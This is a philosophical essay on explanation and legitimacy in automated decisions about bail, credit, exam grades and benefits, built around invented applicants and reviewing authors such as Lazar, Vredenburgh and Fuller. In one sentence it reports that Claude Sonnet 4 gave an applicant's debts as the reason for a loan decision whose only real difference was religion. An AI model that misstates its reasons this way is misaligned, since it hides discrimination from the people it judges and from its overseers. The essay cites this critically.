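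Binns proposes settling these disputes through public reason, the idea that people should justify the rules they impose on each other with principles every reasonable person could accept. He borrows Estlund's example that even if the Pope had a direct line to God, that would not entitle anyone to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The bank would likewise have to defend its model with shared principles, such as equality of opportunity, and perhaps with widely accepted science.

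In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk counts Jocelyn Maclure among those who think that AI systems need explanations to be democratically legitimate. The strictest form of this public-reason view would legally require an organisation that wanted to automate decisions affecting people's rights, wellbeing or opportunities to show that it could explain and justify them. This requirement is most controversial in medicine, because unexplained systems there are often more accurate. A 2023 article, *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, addresses the dispute.

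Shared principles may also fail to settle specific questions. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of a tool that predicts reoffending. With a low cut-off, judges will lock up more people who would not have reoffended, and with a high one they will release more people who do. Reasonable people disagree about how to balance these errors, and each side can appeal to values that the other shares. Stone and Mittelstadt note that John Rawls meant public reason for the basic structure of society, such as its constitution, not for detailed questions like this one.

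Pamuk complains that public reason makes citizens passive, because they receive justifications that meet a standard set by philosophers instead of arguing about the standard. Both criticisms suggest that public reason is better for excluding bad justifications than for choosing among good ones. It would rule out defending the district rule by saying that people from D are unpleasant, but it could not settle whether 620 is the right cut-off.

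### Seeing that one is an equal

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano offers another reason for publicity. He argues that people need to be able to see that institutions treat them as equals, because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and tend to favour their own interests. Philosophers who apply this idea to officials and courts conclude that decisions must rest on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case, and that the person affected and others with a stake must have access to those reasons.

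Machine learning can fail to meet either requirement. If the police fined a woman because people with her model of car often speed, they would have a statistical reason for the fine but no reason based on her driving. Supporters of the argument say that a court has the same problem if it relies uncritically on a risk score. Loomis similarly complained that his score described a group and not him.

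This objection to statistics would also rule out much of what human judges do. A judge who expects a man with twelve arrests to offend again relies on what people with long records tend to do. Nobody can measure a future offence the way police measure a car's speed, so every prediction of one has to draw on the behaviour of other people. The objection is therefore to punishing or detaining people on the basis of predictions, whoever makes them. The requirement of access is easier to defend, since the judge can at least tell the man which facts led her to expect him to reoffend.

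### Authority justified by results

Many people would say that focusing on explanation gets the purpose of authority wrong. In their view, a government exists to do certain things well, and if software helps it do them better, citizens have what they need from it. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people hope for may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems.

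The best-known philosophical basis for this view is Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by using their own judgement. A ship's captain already has reason to avoid the rocks, and a harbour pilot knows where they are. The captain does better to follow the pilot's directions than to weigh each one, and does not need to know how the pilot chose them.

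This describes a judge's relation to a risk tool quite well. If judges want to detain only dangerous people, and they make fewer mistakes when they follow the tool, they have good reason to follow it. It describes the defendant's relation to the tool less well, because the score only influences what someone else does to him and does not help him act on his own reasons.

Stone and Mittelstadt reject the idea that good results alone can entitle anyone to power. Someone might manage a friend's money far better than the friend does, but that doesn't give them the right to take it over. Raz can answer this example because he made an exception for matters that people had better decide for themselves. A harder question for him is how the captain knows that the pilot is any good. People can benefit from following an authority only if they can tell which authorities deserve to be followed, so even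 a theory based on results must require some publicity. A reliable track record would meet that requirement without an account of how each decision was made.

The philosopher Alex John London, whom Lazar is answering, argues that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. The most persuasive example for this view is a medical treatment that works better than the alternatives although nobody knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and few patients had reason to object.

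Lazar first replies that this argument would justify too much. If good results were enough, nobody would have grounds to object to a wise and kind dictator, yet people have reason to overthrow one simply because he is a dictator. He adds that people who hold power illegitimately are unlikely to use it well for long. His second reply rests on the three safeguards that make unexplained treatments acceptable: trials, trustworthy doctors and a shared interest in the patient's recovery.

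### Results that nobody observes

Bail is an example of what happens without these safeguards. Suppose the judges in a county follow a risk tool for 1,000 defendants, releasing 800 and detaining 200. Police rearrest 80 of the released defendants before trial, a rate of 10 per cent. The county can't calculate a rate for the other 200, because they were in jail, so its records would be the same whether 120 of them would have offended or only 20. In the first case, the tool found a dangerous group and the judges detained 80 people unnecessarily. In the second, they detained 180 people unnecessarily, and the group was no more dangerous than the people they released.

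The same gap affects the published accuracy figures for pretrial tools, which can only describe defendants whom judges released.

Lazar goes further and says there is no fact about what a detained defendant would have done. He doesn't need this claim, and it would not distinguish bail from medicine, because a patient who takes one drug never finds out how another would have worked either. Medical researchers work around this by randomly assigning patients to drugs and comparing the groups.

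Lazar thinks that such a trial is inconceivable for detention. It would certainly be wrong to jail people at random, but a county could randomly release a few people it would otherwise have detained. A judge might struggle to explain this to a victim. Researchers can also use the differences in strictness between judges. If courts assign cases to judges at random, the people whom lenient judges release show how some of those detained by strict judges would have behaved. Neither method provides evidence about defendants whom no judge or county would dare to release. So results on bail are partly verifiable, but much less so than results in medicine.

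The other two safeguards are also weaker. A defendant wants to go home, but the court must also consider public safety, and the tool's supplier wants to keep its contract. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, it may make the news, but nobody can show that a detained defendant would have committed none. Judges and suppliers therefore have more to fear from releasing too many people than from detaining too many.

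These points weaken the appeal to results, but they don't show that an explanation would be enough. If Northpointe published every weight in COMPAS, Wisconsin would still not know what its detained defendants would have done if released. Publicity could show citizens that nobody had measured this, and they could then decide whether to accept a tool whose most serious errors go undetected.

### Disclosure and gaming

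Another objection is that people will exploit rules they can see. If businesses knew exactly how a search engine ranks pages, they would design their pages to manipulate the ranking. Lazar replies that the duty to explain is owed to the community, not to each person affected, so the community's elected representatives can receive the explanation in private. He compares this with an army, which should explain its use of AI to the politicians who oversee it, in a secure setting, but not to the enemy.

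This solution would not have been enough in the case of the litter constables. Even if a committee had privately seen a list of their names, the passer-by still could not have told a constable from an impostor. She would have needed the committee to confirm publicly that the man was on the list, and some reason to trust the committee. Private inspection can therefore meet the publicity requirement only if citizens know who the inspectors are, what they checked and what they concluded.

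The danger of gaming also depends on the rule. A defendant can't change his age at first arrest, so telling him that it counts doesn't help him cheat. An applicant who starts making every payment on time to protect his score has probably become a safer borrower. But anyone can install a new browser in a few minutes, so the rule that penalised people for using the one that came with their computer would stop predicting anything once enough people switched. A lender therefore has a reason to hide such a rule, although applicants would be especially likely to challenge it.

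### Private firms

Lazar's argument applies to a company only if the company governs people, which is his first premise. A lender with many competitors has little power over applicants, because they can go elsewhere. A platform has a great deal of power if it enforces copyright law for the state or sets the rules of public debate for millions of people.

Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the question of who is entitled to hold power, which Lazar calls "authority". They assume companies do not need new permission for powers the law already gives them, such as hiring staff, setting insurance premiums or deciding loan terms. New permission is necessary when automation brings in a new party or changes an existing party's power. COMPAS did both by giving Northpointe some of the state's influence over detention and changing how judges make decisions.

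On this account, a lender that writes its own formula may need no further authority, but a supplier that writes one for the lender might. That distinction is odd, since the applicant from district D loses the same 30 points either way. Lazar's emphasis on high stakes seems more useful here. A supplier to one small lender hardly governs anyone, but if every lender in the region buys the same formula, the supplier in effect decides who can borrow.

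Stone and Mittelstadt point out that consent counts only if it is informed and voluntary. Companies often say that their customers have agreed to their terms, but few people know enough about these systems to give informed consent, and many have no reasonable alternative. A defendant can't choose another court, a borrower may find that every lender uses similar software, and a parent may find that the only school without an admissions algorithm is too far away. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so consent protects them least. Lazar adds that people's data can reveal things about others who never consented. Consent may still be enough for minor services that people can easily do without.

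Stone and Mittelstadt have more confidence in democratic authorisation. Legislators do not set individual insurance premiums, but they decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer needs and what kinds of discrimination are illegal. Within those limits, the insurer's experts can make the technical decisions. Governments could authorise automated decision systems in the same way, without asking voters to choose between models. Rich people have more influence over legislation than poor people, but Stone and Mittelstadt reply that an imperfect democratic process can still confer some legitimacy.

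The publicity requirement therefore has a definite role in private business. If the law lets a lender set its own terms so long as it does not discriminate, the public needs to be able to find out whether the lender discriminates. A regulator would need the repayment records for district D, but neither the regulator nor the public would need to know everything about how the lender makes money.

### One decision or the whole system

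Lazar's argument leads more naturally to explaining systems than to explaining every decision. He wants those in power to be able to explain a decision when the community asks, not to send everyone an explanation. An institution may show that it has acted properly either case by case or by explaining the system as a whole, depending on the stakes and what is feasible. A platform's policy on millions of posts can matter a lot, even if hiding a single post may matter very little. Because Lazar's argument is about the whole community, it can't settle whether a decision-subject has a separate claim to an explanation.

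Pamuk puts even more weight on the system. She wants officials to justify what they designed it to achieve, how they trained it, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. Her most telling example is the algorithm that British officials used to predict A-level grades after the pandemic forced them to cancel school-leaving exams. It combined each school's past results with students' ranking within the school and other records, and did not use machine learning. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most.

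A student who learned that a higher ranking would have earned her a better grade would not have discovered this pattern. The public discovered it because officials explained that they wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, so people could see which schools those aims had disadvantaged. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator resigned.

Pamuk thinks the case also exposes a weakness in Lazar's account. The algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, so it seems to pass his tests, yet people condemned it as unfair. This objection is only partly right, because Lazar also asks whether an institution treats like cases alike and acts on the right evidence, and it is doubtful whether a student's grade should depend on how earlier students at her school performed. But Pamuk is right that no existing rule could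 settle how much grade inflation was worth preventing, or which students should lose out as a result. That was a political choice, and voters had good reason to expect politicians to defend it.

Publishing technical details does not guarantee such a defence. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate in person. It published much of its data and methodology, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher observe its staff. This openness mostly helped people with the training to analyse the data, and experts still disagree about whether the tool treats racial groups differently. Pamuk objects that county officials never explained their trade-offs, and the reasons for them, in a public forum that the affected families could reach.

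Supporters of Christiano's approach also look to the wider institution. They would accept opaque software in some public decisions if the government gave public reasons for adopting it and people could appeal to a body that did not use such software. They add that some steps need no explanation even when a person takes them. A police officer who matches a driver to her licence photograph can say little more than that he recognises her, so she loses no explanation if a camera does the job instead.

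Explaining a system still requires records of individual decisions. People needed students' grades to see what the A-level algorithm did to large state schools, and a regulator would need the files of both accepted and refused applicants to test the lender's district rule. An agency must also be able to reconstruct a single case from its records, because a description of the rules does not show that anyone followed them.

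## What is owed to the person decided about

The duty Lazar defends is owed to the community, so a government could fulfil it without telling any applicant why it turned her down. But applicants may have claims of their own, and three invented applicants can help test the arguments. All three applied to the lender with the cut-off of 620 and got the same one-line letter refusing the loan.

| Applicant | Months in job | Missed payments | Lives in D | Score the lender used |
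|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 40, which a clerk typed as 4 | 1 | No | 568 (should be 640) |
| Dina | 40 | 1 | Yes | 610 |
| Grace | 10 | 1 | No | 580 |

Suppose time in a job and missed payments predict who will repay, but living in D does not. Then the lender refused Mark by mistake, Dina by correctly applying a bad rule, and Grace by correctly applying a good one, but none of them can tell this from the letter.

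### Informed self-advocacy

The most developed defence of an individual right to an explanation is Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without being told the charge. Her modern example is Washington, DC, where the school system fired teachers partly because of their scores from a secret statistical model. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain to them.

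Her argument runs as follows:

1. People subject to hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opacity threatens this interest.
3. Explanations of the institution's rules are necessary to protect it.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
5. Therefore, people have a right to them.

Informed self-advocacy includes being able to put one's interests to those who make the rules, plan one's life around the rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. In a hierarchy, a few people have the power to set the rules, while knowledge of how the rules work is scattered among many staff. An institution is non-voluntary, in Vredenburgh's sense, if people can't escape its power or can't reasonably do without what it distributes. Criminal justice meets this test, and credit can too. A bureaucracy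 staffed entirely by people can also violate the right, because nothing in the argument is specific to software.

Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it. People need one to take part in making rules or to challenge how an institution has applied them. She imagines an American regulator asking the public whether internet providers should treat all data equally, without giving any arguments. Most people would not know what to consider. A causal explanation tells people what they generally have to do to get the result they want. For a loan, it describes what helps people in general to repay, not how the model processed one file. Acting on it should make someone more likely to repay, as well as more likely to be approved.

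Grace could use the causal explanation to plan her next application. The normative explanation would help Dina, because once the lender has to say why it deducts 30 points for living in D, she can reply that the factory closure behind the deduction is long past. Vredenburgh thinks a general description of the rules is often enough to expose mistakes. It was enough with Robodebt, because the mistake was in the rule itself, and anyone with seasonal work could see what was wrong with averaging their income over the year. But the mistake in Mark's case was a clerk's slip, and he will find it only if the lender also says why the rule applied to him, since the lender would then have to mention the 4 months.

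One objection is that people need evidence of wrongdoing more than explanations. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Nobody explained the rejections, but knowing the score was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. Without knowing why an employer thinks a personality test or a credit score is relevant, they can't see what is wrong with using it. This is a good reply, but it suggests that people in Behm's position need legal help at least as much as an explanation.

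### Who pays for the explanation

Vredenburgh more or less accepts this. An explanation simple enough for everyone may be too crude to act on, while a detailed one may be useful only to people who can afford an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person would solve the problem but cost institutions too much. She therefore thinks that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and that people should have free access to experts who can help them use those descriptions.

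Her example is Indiana, which tried to automate decisions about who qualified for welfare. Before the change, people who received a notice saying "failure to cooperate" could ring a caseworker to find out which form or signature was missing. Afterward, they had nobody to ring. A caseworker costs money, but most of what she knows is about the institution rather than any one claimant, so she can reuse it for the next person. She also sees many cases. If a hundred people like Behm went to the same adviser, the adviser might notice a pattern none of them could see alone.

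The fourth premise is weaker when the system is inscrutable. Vredenburgh says that an institution can go on using a complex model and explain it with a simpler one, because computer scientists already have cheap methods for this. But Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several studies in which showing people the weight of each input or a counterfactual did not make them better at predicting what the system would do with a new case. An explanation that doesn't help people predict the system can hardly help them plan around it.

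Vredenburgh proposes a fallback standard for systems that nobody can explain well, and it depends on the stakes. If the stakes are low, the right to an explanation does not apply. If an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things to which people are entitled, its procedure must give them some chance to understand how to comply. If it distributes benefits, a vaguer explanation may be enough, because applicants only need to be on an equal footing. On her reading, American law treats credit as an entitlement, so a lender would have trouble defending a model with thousands of inputs. She also admits that explanations are of little use without an appeals process, and that creating more routes to a loan or a job can be better than coaching people to follow the only one available.

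### Due consideration

The philosophers Grant, Behrends and Basl hold that using the outputs of a black box keeps decision-makers from giving people due consideration. Suppose the lender has switched to its model with thousands of inputs, and a loan officer sees only that the model rejects Grace. He doesn't know which facts counted against her, so he can't ask whether they should have counted or whether something else in her file outweighs them. If this wrongs Grace, it does so as soon as he rejects her application, and an accurate explanation a week later wouldn't undo the wrong.

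Grace therefore has a complaint even though the lender was right to refuse her, and neither self-advocacy nor accuracy easily explains why. Mark would benefit more practically, because an officer who read his file might notice that his payslips went back more than four months. The idea helps Dina less, because the original formula is not a black box, and an officer could see the deduction for D, think about it and apply it anyway. She could complain that he considered the wrong thing, but that would be an objection to the rule, not to its opacity.

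People can also fail to give due consideration when no software is involved. The federal judges in the war crimes appeal had full briefs, yet who the defendant was still influenced them as a group. Some decision-makers may even prefer not to know what they are relying on. Harvard's D3 Institute describes an experiment on AI-assisted loan decisions in which people's incentives affected how much they avoided explanations. That difference almost vanished when the researchers replaced the applicants' demographic details with arbitrary ones. The participants apparently wanted to avoid what an explanation might reveal about discrimination and their own pursuit of profit, rather than explanations in general.

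It is hard to say how much consideration a person is owed. A judge who sends someone to prison owes him a great deal of thought. A lender with thousands of small applications can't give each one the same attention without charging more for its loans, and Grace might prefer the cheaper loan. The duty seems strong when a decision is grave and leaves room for judgement, and weak when a simple rule settles it and the officer only has to check the facts.

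### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on consent instead. They describe informed consent as having four parts: one person consents to another doing something to them under a certain explanation. A company that feeds people's data into a learning system can't give a full explanation beforehand, because the system's logic may change during training and the company may find uses for the data that nobody foresaw. Their argument is roughly this:

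1. Informed consent to such uses is incomplete without some assurance that people can trust the company.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards provides this assurance in a way that nothing else does.
3. Therefore, a right to an explanation afterwards helps to complete informed consent.

They divide the right to an explanation in two. A person whom a company has harmed or wronged has a right to a remedial explanation of what happened and why. Their example is Jamie Hansson, whose husband got an Apple Card credit limit twenty times hers, although the couple filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm. People who have suffered no harm still have a right to an updating explanation, which tells them how the company has been using their data so that they can decide whether to keep trusting it.

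Mark clearly has a remedial claim. Dina has one too if the deduction wrongs her, but she can't show that it does until she knows about it. The right to an updating explanation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on harm, and it covers Grace as well.

The second premise claims too much, because a strict independent audit, or a lender's long record of correcting mistakes, might reassure applicants just as well. The argument also helps people least when institutions have the most power over them. Kim and Routledge accept that if an institution may properly act without consent, the right loses much of its basis. A court doesn't need a defendant's consent to sentence him, so their argument offers almost nothing to Eric Loomis, who had far more to lose than someone applying for a credit card.

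It fits consumer credit better. In *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, Lui, Lamb and Durodola note that credit applicants have both the financial industry and the algorithm to distrust. They argue for writing the right to explanation into statute.

### Whether there is any such right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue against such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. In each case, they argue, the explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They add that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of science policy, without good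 reason.

Mark's case suits them quite well. He needs a copy of the data the lender used and someone willing to retype it, but he doesn't need to see the formula. An audit would probably help Dina more than a letter. Grace has not lost anything she was entitled to.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision. They think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. But it is difficult to know how rare these cases are, since the people involved are the least likely to find out about them. Rubel, Castro and Pham point out in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* that many people who lose a home or a job through automated screening never learn why.

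The rarity of mistakes is also a doubtful reason for denying a right. Even if most convictions are sound, every convicted defendant should be able to appeal, because nobody can pick out the unsound ones in advance. Similarly, the lender's three letters are identical, so nobody can tell from them which applicant was wronged. If only people the lender had wronged could demand an explanation, Mark would have to prove the mistake before he could ask about it.

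The strength of this reply depends on how burdensome the right would be. It easily justifies giving every applicant a copy of their data and the main rule, but not a long investigation of every refusal on the small chance of finding a typing error. Karlan and Kugelberg's argument against a right that demanding is stronger than this reply.

### Judging the outcomes

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor doubts that anyone can supply the explanations people want. She assumes that difference-makers, the factors without which an event would not have happened, can at least partly explain it. A bank could tell a mortgage applicant that her short loan history made the difference. But loan history might matter because it shows how responsibly people borrow, or only because it correlates with wealth. The applicant can't judge whether the bank is fair until she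 knows which reason applies.

Elanor Taylor sees three obstacles. First, it isn't clear that anyone can reliably find the factors that made the difference to a complex system's decision. Second, asking for the reasons behind those factors may not make sense, because a model has no more reasons for its output than a cloud has for raining. Third, if society took the demand seriously, it would have to scrutinise banks, hospitals and police forces far more closely than it ever scrutinised bank managers or actuaries.

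The cloud is a fair comparison for a model with thousands of inputs, but not for the lender as a whole, because a manager put district D into the formula and presumably had a reason. Elanor Taylor grants that a system may reflect the reasons of the company that uses it, but says companies usually keep these secret too. That is true, but a company can disclose its reasons, and a right to explanation would be one way to make it do so.

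Elanor Taylor's alternative is to judge systems by what they do. If automated decisions consistently favour the rich or hold back social mobility, people can object without knowing how the system works or what anyone intended. This would help Dina, because an audit could expose the deduction even if she never complained. It would not help Mark, whose typing error would not show up in the averages. Grace would learn that the system is generally accurate, but not what to do next. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's ability to run their own lives.

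Buijsman argues that people who care only about outcomes still have a reason to want explanations, because a system's accuracy can differ from that of the decisions people make with it. He describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort. People can also trust a system too little. In another study, participants trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their first answer when the system's was different.

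These studies show that an accurate system can fail to improve decisions, but not that explanations would fix this. Buijsman reports that the usual kinds of explanation have made little or no difference to performance. A few studies had better results with explanations designed for the task, which made the system's answer easier to check. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better decisions in practice, nobody can object to it on outcomes alone.

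He proposes that officials stop using AI for outputs that amount to the decision itself. They could still use it in other roles, as long as they could explain the final decision without referring to the AI. For example, a lender could have software compare each application with the applicant's payslips and flag any differences. The software could be opaque, because an officer could check any flagged difference by looking at the payslip. This would probably have saved Mark's application.

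### Criteria that nobody can state in advance

In the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz raise a newer objection specifically to the argument from self-advocacy. To help people stand up for themselves, an explanation must be reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check it). They argue that both demands conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria and can't set them beforehand. Requiring full explanations would then make decisions systematically worse, so the interest in self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. They still think institutions sometimes owe full explanations, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

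They find the trade-off in human decisions as well as in AI. For example, an editor may be choosing the first staff of a new magazine. If she has to publish checkable criteria and stick to them, every rejected candidate can hold her to them. But she may learn what the magazine needs only by reading the applications, and the best candidate may have a quality she hadn't thought to include.

Buijsman notes that researchers have looked for a clear trade-off between a model's explainability and its accuracy and have not found one. This counts against the common assumption that opaque models are always better, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Cordasco and Véliz limit their claim to decisions whose criteria are open. Loan-scoring models have a fixed target, repayment, so results for them may not carry over to the editor.

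The objection hardly applies to Mark, because correcting his file would make the lender more accurate. It doesn't apply to Dina either, because the deduction for D has no predictive value, so the lender could drop it without losing anything. Only Grace's explanation could reduce accuracy. If the lender had to replace its complex model with one she could check, it might refuse more people who would have repaid, which would harm them as well as the lender. Grace's wish for a fuller account doesn't seem strong enough to justify that.

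### What each applicant loses

Mark loses the loan and perhaps the next one too. Rubel and colleagues describe Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who lost a job at the Red Cross because a background report attributed another Catherine Taylor's drug charge to her. The company that supplied the report said it could not alter its sources, and she soon found at least ten more companies with false reports about her. She at least knew what she had to disprove, unlike Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her severely injured son Mikhail to move into her flat so that she could care for him. The screening software flagged Mikhail to the building's manager as having a disqualifying record, but did not show what the record was. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but neither the manager nor his mother had enough information to dispute the result.

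Rubel and colleagues call this an informational wrong, separate from the loss of the job or the flat. Someone could suffer it even if another employer hired them the next day. This wrong is easier to prevent than to repair, since institutions rarely reverse a decision after discovering that it was based on a faulty report. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) likewise warns that rights to explanation will often come too late for the person who needed them. The lender should therefore show Mark his data before it makes a final decision.

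The explanation also has to contain something the person can use. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), most of the experts who examined a bank's explanations found them unhelpful for understanding the decision or judging whether it was lawful. This was true whether or not the bank had decided correctly.

Dina loses the chance to object to a rule that also affects everyone else in her district, and a partial explanation might not give her that chance. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) argues that such explanations, though meant to return some power to applicants, give decision-makers a new power to choose what applicants see. Even with full disclosure, an adviser with fifty refusal letters from D would have a much better chance than Dina of proving the rule unfair.

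Grace loses the least, and some people in her position wouldn't mind going without an explanation. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) suggested that explanations can be unnecessary when the reason is obvious or when someone has already verified that the system is accurate. But one thought an explanation would help a rejected job applicant accept that they simply hadn't met the criteria, and others saw explaining as a mark of respect. Grace needs either 20 more months in her job or a clean payment record. The lender could tell her so in one sentence, and without it she may reasonably suspect she was treated like Dina.

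## Being understood by the one who judges

If the lender tells Grace to wait 20 months, she understands the lender better, but the lender still knows little about her beyond what goes into the formula. People who lose a case often complain that the judge did not understand them, and they can mean several things by it.

Suppose a benefits agency stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments without good cause. Nora and Paul have identical files. Both have been out of work for five months, and both missed their appointments on 3 and 17 May. Nora's father had a stroke in April, and she had nobody to leave him with. Paul thought the appointments were pointless and stayed in bed.

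### Facts, accounts and experience

For a judge, understanding people can mean having the relevant facts about them. The agency's files contain nothing about a stroke, so an official or a computer using only those files has to treat Nora and Paul alike. The agency could fix this by adding a question about caring duties to its form, and software could use Nora's answer as easily as an official could. A person's main advantage here is that they might notice a fact nobody thought to ask about.

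A judge can also understand someone's own account and answer it. Nora says that she rang before the first appointment and a clerk told her not to worry. The agency replies that it has no record of a call. Nora says she rang the local branch, which doesn't keep records. A judge who follows this exchange sees that the missing record now proves very little, and must either accept her account or find a better reason to reject it. A judge can also understand Paul's account and still rule against him, telling him that finding appointments dull is no excuse because attending them is a condition of getting the money.

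Finally, a judge can know what it is like to be in the person's position. Someone who has nursed a confused parent knows why Nora couldn't just slip out for an hour, while others might wonder why she didn't ask a neighbour to sit with him.

A judge can have any of these without the others. A tribunal member who nursed her own father might never read Nora's letter, while one who has never cared for anyone might read it carefully and deal with every point. People also don't always benefit when a judge knows more about them. In the war crimes appeal, the federal judges knew far more about the two generals than the legal question required, and that knowledge seems to have hurt the unrepentant one.

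*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) objects to the common argument that machines must be an improvement because human decisions are so flawed. It argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Experience of hardship probably helps with these, but people can often put what they learned from it into words. Nora can explain that her father panics with strangers, and a judge with no experience of strokes can take that into account. Experience matters more when people can't explain their situation, or when the judge has to decide how much hardship it is fair to expect someone to bear.

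### Someone who has to respond

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that answering arguments was central to what courts do. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he argued that adjudication differs from other ways of deciding things in how the affected person takes part. People take part in elections by voting, in contracts by bargaining, and in adjudication by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour.

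Fuller distinguished courts by the framework they work within, which gives each side a chance to argue. He held that anything that makes this chance meaningless destroys the adjudication. He considered the objection that the office of judge is what matters, so that as long as there is a judge and a chance to appear, litigants may argue, plead or even invite the judge to throw dice. He answered that the judges at an agricultural fair also have to be impartial, yet ranking cattle is not a trial. If an official lets Nora talk for an hour and then decides from the file alone, she has not had a hearing in Fuller's sense.

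Fuller did not think a court always had to give reasons, but he pointed out that without them the parties have to take it on faith that the judge understood and considered their arguments.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a moral reason for listening to the person being judged. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, he argues that the rule of law requires fair procedures, such as a hearing before an impartial tribunal, as well as clear rules that people can know in advance. In a passage quoted on the blog Pryor Thoughts (2012), he says that applying a norm to a person is not like deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house". An inspector can learn everything relevant about a house by examining it, but a person has a point of view and can explain what they did. The law respects their dignity by paying attention to this.

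Waldron's argument explains why having the facts is not enough. Even if the agency could find out about the stroke from hospital records, it would still owe Nora a chance to speak. It owes Paul one too, even though he doesn't have a very good explanation.

### A machine that puts the case better

Suppose Nora sends the tribunal four rambling pages, and a language model turns them into half a page that sets out the dates, the call to the branch and why the stroke was good cause. She reads it and says it is exactly what she meant. The model seems to have grasped her point, since it expressed it better than she did. The American Arbitration Association's system already does something similar when it summarises the parties' submissions and prompts them to correct the summaries.

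But a good summary does not show that anyone has answered Nora, because her account also has to be able to change the result. A model could summarise the phone call perfectly and then refuse her for an unrelated reason, much as Claude Sonnet 4 cited an applicant's debts when the only difference between two loan files was a sentence about religion. Nora would have a good complaint if rerunning the case without the phone call never changed the result and nothing explained why the call didn't matter.

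The improved version may also not be entirely her own. If the model added that the agency should have offered her a telephone appointment, a point that had never occurred to her, she would probably approve it. The tribunal would then be deciding a case that the model had partly written. A good lawyer also adds points that a client hasn't thought of, but the lawyer is on the client's side and does not go on to write the judgment.

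AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a real plan of this sort. Nevada wanted generative AI to read the transcripts and documents from unemployment benefit hearings, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify each claim. A human referee would review the recommendation, then sign the decision if they agreed or revise it if they disagreed. The agency would investigate any discrepancy. Nevada aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

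Under this plan, claimants would still have a hearing, but the model would get only the transcript and could not ask a claimant what she meant. A referee could not read much of that transcript in five minutes. If the model misunderstood Nora, the referee would have little time to notice and a reason not to look, because disagreeing would take more work than signing, as with the arbitration association's draft awards.

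### Judges who could be in the dock

A language model could probably describe a day with a stroke patient more vividly than most judges, but it will never have to live through one. Nor will it ever lose its benefits. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, build an argument about democracy on this kind of difference. They want a defence of human judgement that would survive even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. It goes roughly like this:

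1. In a democracy, people judge one another as equals.
2. Judge and judged are equals only if the judge is also liable to face judgement, so that the two could in principle swap places.
3. A machine cannot face judgement or suffer its effects.
4. Therefore, a machine that judges people violates democratic equality, however accurate it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors go home after the verdict and live under the same criminal law as the defendant, so they have reason to think "there but for the grace of god". Brennan-Marquez and Henderson claim that this explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons to keep juries, but not that juries began for this reason. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

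The second premise fits jurors better than it fits many judges. An immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, a youth court judge is too old to be a young offender, and the official who hears Nora's appeal may have a secure salary and never need benefits. If judges must be liable under the very law they apply, none of the three qualifies. They all do if liability under some law is enough, since even the immigration judge could be tried for theft, but that possibility gives her little reason to think about what deportation is like.

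A defender could say that the immigration judge, if born in another country, might have been a migrant too, which a machine could never be. This difference is real, but the argument then depends on whether judges actually imagine themselves in the other person's place. Many probably don't, and those who do may find it easier with people who resemble them.

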